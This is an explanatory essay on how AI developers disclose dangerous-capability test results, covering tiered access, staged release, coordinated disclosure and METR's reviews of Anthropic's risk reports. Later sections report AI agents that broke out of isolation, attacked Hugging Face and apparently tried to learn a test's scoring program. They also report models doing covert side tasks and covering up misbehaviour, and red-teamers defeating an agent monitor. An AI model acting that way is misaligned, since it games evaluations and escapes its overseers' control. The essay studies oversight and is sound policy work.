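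The case shows how hard it is to judge whether a single detail is too dangerous to publish, even for experts with full access to the evidence. The 18 voting members had read the same manuscripts, questioned the scientists and heard a classified briefing. Twelve concluded that the data in Fouchier's paper were "not immediately enabling", while six thought they were "immediately and directly enabling". An AI company that says a detail is too dangerous to publish may be sincere, but equally qualified people may disagree.

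Secrecy was also weaker than it looked. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw either paper. He and Kawaoka then discovered that their teams had independently found some of the same mutations, which Fouchier called "a shock to me and to Yoshi" (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012)). Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote to NIH to criticise the March meeting. His letter leaked within days, revealing that Fouchier had another, more worrying, unpublished result.

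Osterholm's main argument for caution still holds despite all this. He repeatedly told his colleagues, "You can't unring a bell." Leaking the general result is less serious than publishing a complete method, and an attacker who had only the result might never find the rest. The government could not have enforced silence. Gottron and Shea note that it had no authority over the journals and had already failed once to influence publishers over a paper that raised security concerns.

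Incomplete information also made the finding seem more alarming. Scientific American reports that Fouchier described his work in ominous terms in Malta, and that some people didn't understand before the WHO meeting that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill ferrets. The NSABB later explained that Fouchier's virus could spread through the air but was lethal only when researchers put it into the ferrets' noses or windpipes. A careful public summary could have included this from the start without explaining how to make the virus.

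### Vetted access to protein designs in 2025

Thirteen years later, a team of scientists arranged the kind of access that the board had wanted. The work began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues used AI to produce altered versions of the genetic code for the poison ricin. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the team sent its sequences to four such companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening.

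Horvitz took the results to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, arrived with the paper and told the team they probably didn't want to distribute it. Microsoft's technical report on the work is dated 27 October 2023, and Horvitz lists it as a "framing study" in *The Paraphrase Project*. The team then worked with others in the field to repair the screening software.

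*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, publicly reports that thousands of altered sequences had escaped detection and that updated software can catch such sequences. But the sensitive data and code are available only through an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to store this material and run the sharing programme permanently. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

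The arrangement shows that a journal, a company and an outside custodian can agree on vetted access, which the US government couldn't organise in the spring of 2012. It also addresses two weaknesses of private sharing. The authors don't have to answer each request themselves, and a permanent endowment gives Microsoft less influence over the custodian than yearly payments would.

It was easier than bird flu in one important respect, because the team could help repair the weakness before describing it, whereas no software update protects people against a new flu virus. How well the system works also depends on who gets access and how long they wait. IBBIS could show how well it works by publishing how many requests it approves and refuses, and any errors that approved readers find in the original work.

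### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed a similar division for tests of whether AI models could help with biological weapons. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, published on 18 March 2025, sorts information into three tiers. The middle tier is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. The most restricted tier is for the developer and the few others who need the information to act on it, such as evaluators or national security officials.

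The company in the invented trial could divide its data like this:

| Tier | What the Forum puts there | Data from the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | The research question, general field, outline of the method, type of participants, models tested, safe sample tasks, method of analysis, main results and limitations | 100 novices in two random groups, two days each; the model's version and settings; 10 and 20 successes; the interval; the single main outcome |
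| **Trusted networks** | The full threat scenario, detailed methods, detailed analysis, and how evaluators brought out the model's abilities | The name of the procedure and the dangerous step it represents; the laboratory protocol; the marking scheme; the novices' conversations with the model |
| **Private** | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private datasets | Any trick the testers found for getting past the safeguards; any biology data used to improve the model |

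With the public data, a legislator could calculate the interval and see how uncertain the result is. The trusted network's data would let another laboratory repeat the trial or argue that the procedure is nothing like the dangerous step. Almost nobody needs the private data to judge the finding, but the company's engineers need to know the trick to block it.

The Forum shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. The AAIMES Network instead wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to withhold only what could help criminals or spoil the test. It tells evaluators who withhold a hazardous dataset to explain how they built and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps include some invented examples. Both approaches may lead to withholding a clearly harmful detail, such as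 a recipe, but when nobody is sure whether a detail is harmful, the Forum would withhold it, while the Network would expect the evaluator to have a reason for doing so.

Experts who advised the Forum also disagreed about whether developers should publish how they had brought out a model's abilities. Many wanted this, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put a general account of these methods in the middle tier. It suggested that developers might still tell the public how many hours they had spent on the work. That figure is useful, though it doesn't show how good the prompting was.

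### Trade secrets and weak work

The Forum's reasons for secrecy are partly commercial. It would restrict some test materials because they are hazardous and others because they are proprietary. It cites misuse, commercial concerns and attention hazards as reasons for secrecy about training data. Bostrom's catalogue also includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a company's intellectual property.

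A company may have a fair claim to its trade secrets, but the public has less reason to defer to it on those than on a recipe for a weapon. If the company says only that it withheld details "for safety and other reasons", readers can't tell how much it withheld for safety. It could label each omission as hazardous, commercially sensitive or likely to contaminate future tests. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these labels, and a vetted reader could check them.

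Labels do less to expose weak work, because a company that ran a poor trial could call its whole protocol hazardous, and only someone who sees the protocol can tell whether that is true. The choice of vetted readers is therefore important, but the Forum does not specify who should make it. If the company decides, it can leave out its most persistent critics. An independent custodian like IBBIS could apply the same rules to critics and supporters.

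### The details of uplift trials

The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, even though it thinks most public tests benefit from open discussion of their methods. There is a good argument for this. A team running such a study has to divide a dangerous project into steps, and the detailed results may show which steps novices fail and where the model helps them. A criminal could use those results to decide what to ask the model.

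But uplift trials are also the tests whose methods most need checking. If the company in the invented trial had given the search group one day and the model group two, the extra time might explain the entire difference. The same would be true if more people in the model group had worked in a kitchen and were used to measuring carefully. Readers can't rule out these explanations unless they know how the company ran the trial.

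Much of this information, such as how the company assigned people to groups and how many dropped out, has nothing to do with biology. The company can publish that part and share the procedure, the marking scheme and the model's advice only with vetted readers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a team can disclose a good deal about an uplift study.

The Forum's public tier seems to allow most of this, because it includes participants' performance, the method of analysis and limits on statistical power. But the Forum puts "detailed analysis" in the middle tier without explaining how it differs from ordinary analysis, so a cautious company could decide that a confidence interval belongs there. The Forum could prevent that by listing sample sizes, counts and intervals among what developers should normally publish.

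### Claims of danger and claims of safety

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Their reasons are that such a finding should be safer to publish, and that outsiders should be able to examine a claim people will rely on. But when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk.

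The first reason has two weaknesses. If a model fails a test about making a weapon, its answers are safer to publish, but the test questions are still dangerous when printed with their correct answers. The reasoning also assumes that the developer is right about the model, which is what outside reviewers are supposed to check.

The second reason is much better, because a false claim of safety can expose millions of people to a dangerous product, while a false alarm usually does damage that is easier to reverse. This difference justifies demanding a lot of evidence for safety, but it doesn't explain why a claim of danger should come with so little.

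Applied broadly, the rule would leave claims of danger the least checkable. Suppose the company in the invented trial tests two models. With the first, 11 of 50 novices succeed, compared with 10 of 50 using search alone, and the company publishes everything. With the second, it records 20 successes and publishes only the words "high risk". Now suppose that eight of those 20 people did not really meet the standard for success. The correct result would be 12 of 50:

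- Difference: 12/50 − 10/50 = 4 percentage points
- Approximate 95% interval: −12 to 20 points

The company would have raised an alarm over an inconclusive result. Outsiders could have found a similar mistake in the reassuring report, but nobody could have found this one, and the alarming report is more likely to reach a Senate hearing.

The Forum's wording allows a narrower reading. It lets researchers keep "potentially-harmful information" private, and a count of successes hardly qualifies, so the company would still withhold its protocol but would publish the figures 10 and 20. But the example of publishing only a risk level suggests withholding the figures too, and a nervous company would probably follow it.

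If every developer published comparable counts, a criminal could look up which model had helped novices most. The Forum worries about this and advises against drawing undue attention to models that are both unusually helpful to criminals and poorly protected. It may be right to delay naming such a model until its developer has improved the safeguards. But when a company has already named a model as "high risk", publishing the counts draws little further attention to it and helps lawmakers judge whether the evidence is strong.

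Under a better rule, disclosure would depend on what each detail reveals, regardless of the result. For both models in the example, sample sizes, counts and intervals would be public, and the protocol would go to vetted readers. If a company had to hide the counts, it could let a vetted reader examine them and publish a verdict on whether they support the claim. For the second model, that reader might have noticed the eight mistaken successes before anyone told the Senate.

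## Staged release, in which details follow later

A company that withholds a laboratory protocol this year may have no good reason to withhold it next year. Under *staged release*, a developer publishes a finding first and its details later, on a timetable or when some condition is met. A complete plan states what the developer will publish at once, what it will publish later, and what will trigger each stage. If the company in the invented trial announces that "the model doubles success" and adds only "details to follow", readers can't tell whether it is delaying the details or refusing to release them, because it hasn't said what it will publish or when.

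### How software researchers do it

Staged release comes from *coordinated disclosure* in software security. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the program, gives them time to fix it (commonly 90 days), and then publishes the details. Anthropic uses the same arrangement for the flaws Mythos found, with a longer limit of 135 days.

Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that a hospital booking system accepts any password. She tells the manufacturer that day, the manufacturer issues a patch on 20 April, and she publishes her method on 30 May. By then, hospitals that installed the patch are protected from the flaw, and other researchers can check her work. She would have published even if the manufacturer had ignored her, so manufacturers have a reason to fix flaws quickly.

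A dangerous ability in an AI model may have no patch. If a model can explain how to grow a lethal virus, safeguards may stop it from answering, but people are still just as vulnerable to the virus. Lasting fixes, such as vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, depend on other people and may take years. If the public has already downloaded the model, the developer can't be sure the safeguards will stay on. The laboratory instructions are therefore just as dangerous after a 90-day delay, so there is no natural date for releasing them.

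The deadline also puts little pressure on an AI company that tests its own model. In software, an outsider often sets the deadline and can publish the details if the manufacturer misses it. The AI company is the finder, the manufacturer and the publisher, so nobody else has the details to publish if it misses its own deadline.

Some AI findings fit the software pattern. Microsoft and its partners could repair the DNA-screening software before they described its weakness, and a developer can usually block a particular trick for getting past its filters. For other findings, the developer needs a substitute for a patch.

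### Substitutes for a patch

A fixed date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to enforce, since anyone can see whether the company has met it. But the danger may not have passed by then, so a fixed date works best for material that is harmless but takes time to prepare, such as participants' results with their names removed.

The developer could instead wait until safeguards are in place. Safeguards are the closest equivalent to a patch, as long as the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI lost that control in 2022. It let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

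A developer could also publish the details once comparable models are widely available, because withholding them protects very little if anyone can download a model that gives the same help. But by then the ability has already spread and it is too late for the public to prepare, so the warning has to come much earlier.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

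OpenAI did not mention any later stages in its February announcement. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second version. The sizes below are in *parameters*, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and sample texts |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
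| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and on early research by partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | An updated report and a better detector |

The GPT-2 release differs from the invented trial because OpenAI was delaying the model more than the data about it. But the model was also the evidence, since outsiders had to run it to find out whether it could write convincing propaganda. In February they had samples hand-picked by OpenAI and its estimate that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects.

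Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI found people discussing misuse, a few of them with explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was carrying them out. Most of these people seemed to understand little about the technology. The team thought press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement had prompted the discussion, an example of an attention hazard. The discussion had declined by May.

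Partner organisations tested the larger versions before the public could. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

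The best available countermeasure was a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. That sounds high, but suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2 and the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind:

- Machine-written posts it flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Human posts it flags by mistake: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Share of flagged posts that are machine-written: 95 / 590 ≈ 16%

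In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about 91% of the flagged posts in this example would be machine-written. The detector, the nearest thing to a patch, was therefore not ready in November. OpenAI acknowledged this and released the full model anyway.

It gave several reasons, including the many beneficial uses people had found for the smaller versions and the lack of "strong evidence of misuse so far". By August, OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one pair of researchers published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because determined people could build the model themselves. By November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it completed the last stage partly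 to give other developers a full test case.

### Was the alarm over GPT-2 supported?

According to CSET, many AI researchers thought OpenAI was creating hype and making its work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed its caution. IEEE Spectrum called the media's reaction overblown and quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who was struck by how "unremarkable" the technology was. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

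Others argued about whether OpenAI should withhold GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* held that withholding it was unnecessary for safety and would harm research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company on the grounds that fake media was easier to make than ever and people depended more than ever on social media for the truth. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though Howard said he wasn't ready to claim he knew the right answer.

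EFF's complaint is the best supported. In February, OpenAI had no published experiment on whether GPT-2's text deceived people, and no measure of how much it would help a propagandist who could already hire writers. The company admitted it was unsure of its decision, which it called an experiment, but this did little to make the headlines less alarming.

The later evidence doesn't show that the alarm was false, either. If nobody misused the smaller versions, the full model may have been harmless, or the delay may have worked. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that forum monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, the groups best able to exploit the model.

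OpenAI was also vague about what would change its release plans. In August it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could affect the full model's release, but it did not specify which findings. So when the Middlebury team reported that extremists could retrain GPT-2 for propaganda, outsiders could not judge whether that finding should have stopped the release. The partners were not fully independent, because OpenAI's standard agreement let it block their publications on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

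### Who should hear first

Two proposals adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes that outsiders who find flaws in a company's model send the developer a standard report. A shared coordination centre would pass the report to others affected, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. The scheme brings back the independent finder that software disclosure relies on, but outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use.

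O'Brien and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI abilities, including those a developer discovers before release. Anyone who finds one, whether a developer, contractor, independent researcher or government tester, would report it to a coordinating office, preferably inside the US government. The office would sort the reports and send the serious ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for cybersecurity, other AI companies or firms that make DNA.

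O'Brien and colleagues want the law to set deadlines for developers' reports but do not propose specific ones. They cite two precedents from cyber security. A 2022 US law gives certain organisations 72 hours to report an incident, and federal agencies have one hour. They estimate that the office would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

Under the proposed protections, a company could report a result without risking regulatory penalties or the loss of trade secrets, and an employer could not punish a whistleblower. Evaluators may need legal protection even to run a test. If a model can work out classified nuclear information, for instance, prompting it to do so might be a crime.

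In one of the proposal's imagined cases, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, the cyber security agency repeats the test, and the government and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little. The example is persuasive because computer networks can be patched. A biological threat would be harder to defend against, and the early warning might give defenders only part of the time they need.

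This scheme could prevent some policy distortion, because the officials who receive a report would see evidence and could have experts check it. US Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that being scared of advanced models was not enough for him to write a law, and that he would need to know what the threat was. But O'Brien and colleagues designed the process to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out, unlike a software disclosure deadline, which forces publication. Voters, and legislators who don't receive the report, could still hear about a danger without seeing the evidence for it.

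The proposal also assumed that companies would have to report some test results under Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. O'Brien and colleagues had already doubted that the order's legal basis could support permanent reporting, and wanted Congress to replace it.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, but sometimes later. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on its safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

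Even a system card published on time may come too late, because a model can be dangerous before its release. METR points out that thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before using a model widely inside the company. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear about an ability closer to when the company notices it.

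Some delay is reasonable, because announcing that a company has an unreleased model unusually good at hacking alerts thieves to a target. METR accepts that secrecy gives a little protection here, and compares the situation to finding a software flaw, which the finder need not announce the same day. A confidential report to the government would let officials prepare without publicizing the model.

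Tying disclosure to release would also mean that staff had to write the report while the company was rushing to launch a product, and that unreleased models got no report. A quarterly report covering every model in serious use, released or not, would avoid both problems. It could come up to three months after a discovery, which is tolerable only if models improve slowly enough for the last report to remain a fair guide to current models. Urgent findings would need to be reported sooner.

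Delay does the most harm when officials act quickly. Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trump signed his executive order 56 days later. If Anthropic had reported a flaw to a maintainer on the day of the announcement, its 135-day limit would have let it keep the details secret until 20 August, 11 weeks after the order. Evidence published after a decision can only help people reverse it, and reversing a law is usually harder than amending a bill.

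A developer should therefore publish any figures that could change a decision together with the alarm, and leave only the other details for later.

### A timetable for the invented trial

Suppose the last of the 100 novices finishes on 1 March 2027, while the company is using the model only internally. It could commit itself to this timetable:

| Date or trigger | Who is told | What they receive |
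|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027 | The national AI institute | The counts, the protocol, the novices' conversations with the model, and any trick that gets past the safeguards |
| 15 March 2027 | The public | The rewritten headline with its counts and interval, the institute's statement, this timetable, and a hash commitment for each document still secret |
| 13 June 2027 | The public | How the company recruited and assigned the novices, how many dropped out, and each person's result without a name |
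| The safeguards pass an agreed test | Other developers, then the public 90 days later | How testers got past the old safeguards |
| A freely downloadable model reaches an agreed score | The public | The parts of the model's advice that the institute judges no longer add to the danger |
| 15 March 2028 | The public | Everything still secret, or the institute's reasons for keeping it secret and the date of its next review |

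A company could keep postponing the first deadline by calling its results preliminary and recruiting a few more novices. To prevent this, it should register the number of participants in advance, and the deadline should run from the day the last one finishes, whether or not anyone has analysed the results. The institute should also know about the trial before it begins, because otherwise the company could abandon it without telling anyone if the results were embarrassing.

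The company can choose the timing of the 15 March announcement. If it wanted a particular bill to pass, it could schedule the trial so that the announcement came out just before the vote and the fuller results just after. Including the counts in the announcement removes much of the advantage of this timing.

The company could meet the 13 June deadline by publishing a mostly redacted document. A single hash of the whole file would not let readers check a redacted copy, because redaction changes the hash. The timetable therefore requires a separate hash for each document. The company would have to add a long random string to any short document before hashing it, so that nobody could discover its contents by hashing guesses.

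The safeguards trigger is easy to abuse if the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. It could declare success early so it can launch, or never declare it to keep an embarrassing weakness secret. An agreed test would make both harder. For example, the institute might make 300 independent attempts with the old trick and require every one to fail. If the trick still worked 1% of the time, the chance of passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company could still prepare for the exact wording of the attempts, so the institute should vary the wording and keep it private.

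If details are to be published once other developers have comparable models, companies could dispute what counts as comparable. A company that wanted to publish could point to a weak model with a good score on one easy test, while one that wanted to delay could insist on a match in every respect. Naming the test and the score in March 2027 would limit this, although rivals could then train a model to do well on that test. The trigger also depends on knowing what other developers have built. Solaiman and colleagues were largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2, and this kind of information may be harder to get now that AI companies have billions of dollars in revenue to protect.

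The timetable has a review in March 2028 instead of a publication date because some details may never become safe to publish. But the institute could renew the secrecy every year without much thought, especially if the company provides all the arguments. To guard against this, the institute could ask a scientist with no ties to the company to argue for publication at each review, and could report how often it has agreed to publish.

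## Outside reviewers, regulators and the rules on redaction

In the timetable for the invented trial, the national AI institute sees evidence that the public may never see. The institute is an *outside reviewer*, which means it is independent of the developer. Outside reviewers can be government bodies, non-profit organisations or commercial auditors. A legislator can rely on a reviewer's verdict only if the reviewer saw enough evidence to find mistakes and was free to report them.

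### What a reviewer needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides a reviewer's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. With *black-box* access, reviewers can only put questions to the model and read its output. *Grey-box* access also gives them a partial view of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them retrain it on their own data. *White-box* access gives them a full view. The paper combines these with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information to make three levels:

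| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Black-box | Minimal: assertions about the results, such as yes-or-no answers | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| **2** | Grey-box | Substantial: a detailed description of the methods | A large jump in ability |
| **3** | White-box | Comprehensive: full internal reports and transcripts | A release that depends on the reviewer's results |

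These levels suit a reviewer who runs new tests on a model better than one who checks a finding the company has already made. The paper counts sample sizes and confidence intervals as "substantial" information, but a good public report on the invented trial would already include them. A reviewer checking the finding needs the full records, but would gain little from seeing the model's internal workings. The paper allows for such combinations, since a company need not offer the same level of access in every respect.

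One kind of access can't always replace another. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find by questioning a model, however many documents the reviewer has. Documents are also of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read them. The EU's code of practice for large AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed, so they may miss a danger or overestimate one.

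Companies have legitimate worries about giving reviewers access. An evaluator who sees the model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Reviewers can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce these risks with supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and confidentiality agreements, but the agreements may also limit what reviewers can tell the public.

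### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report covered *sabotage*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

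For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and question key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. An early draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. After Anthropic revised its report and answered more questions, the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

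METR also judged Anthropic's redactions, asking four questions:

- How much do the redactions cover, and what kind of information?
- Are the company's stated reasons for them sound?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do they hide anything that bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

A legislator most needs to know whether the missing passages could change the conclusion. In the 2025 report, METR found only two pieces of hidden information that mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these secret, but recommended summarising them. The final public report stated that METR had received them.

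Anthropic made five redactions in its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

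The same review corrected an alarming result. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR published this, and without the review the public would have had only the original result. The correction made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

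### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave answers suggesting that it could or might. Anthropic discussed these answers with the five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

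METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an updated version that assumes Anthropic will correct this, so it doesn't criticize how the company presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original review instead.

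A more serious fault was that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did, even though a 40% chance is concerning. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" and surveying more people.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. A legislator who heard only that "METR agrees with Anthropic" would not learn of this criticism, so a reviewer should give separate verdicts on the developer's conclusion and on its evidence.

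### When the important evidence stays secret

METR ran a much deeper investigation between August and October 2026 into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, computing data and staff surveys, and arranged about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

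METR was free to publish its general conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and it used that right. A German translation of its statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

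METR published an estimate, based on scores in a range of tests, that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress. Readers can therefore check the claim about the present more easily than the forecast, though the forecast matters more to a government deciding how soon to act.

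Thezvi accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but urged Congress to subpoena the full version. Anthropic's reason for secrecy supports that idea, because a confidential reading by a few committee members would reveal much less to competitors than publication would. But the members might need expert help, since even researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

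### Who decides whether a review appears

Anthropic checked METR's 2026 reviews of the sabotage and research-automation reports before publication. The company could remove confidential information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto a whole review. It vetoed neither review, and the only change it obtained was a vaguer description of one minor problem. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

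A veto is especially dangerous if the company can try several reviewers. Suppose a report is unsound, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. A company that asks three reviewers and publishes only a favourable verdict will get at least one approval with this probability:

- 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Even if every reviewer were honest and fairly careful, the public would still see an approval almost half the time. Announcing every review when it begins makes it harder to withhold one, because people can ask what happened to any that are missing. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed a veto.

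METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes another pilot, which was easier to leave because any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. It said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, although the terms were better than earlier ones that required company approval for some of its evaluation reports.

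### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Investigating an incident is different from reviewing a report, because the company may not know what happened either. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI had warned the public. OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit group that studies AI safety, published their own. METR's brief investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

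Some of these findings are more certain than others. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, and investigators can count messages if they have complete records. The motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR had warned that a model might pursue a bad aim without putting its reasoning into words, so an agent's written explanation may be incomplete.

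Three reports are useful because different people can notice different mistakes. But if the investigators all relied on the same logs from OpenAI, a gap in those logs could mislead all of them. The agents may also interfere with the evidence. In October, METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

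METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September, so lawmakers did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Their work tested whether OpenAI could catch future incidents, which investigating this one could not establish.

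### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how involved outside evaluators were. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could in principle cover statements that overstate the risk as well as those that understate it.

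SB 53 allows a developer to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the redactions. The developer has to address the first two of METR's four questions itself and can ignore the other two.

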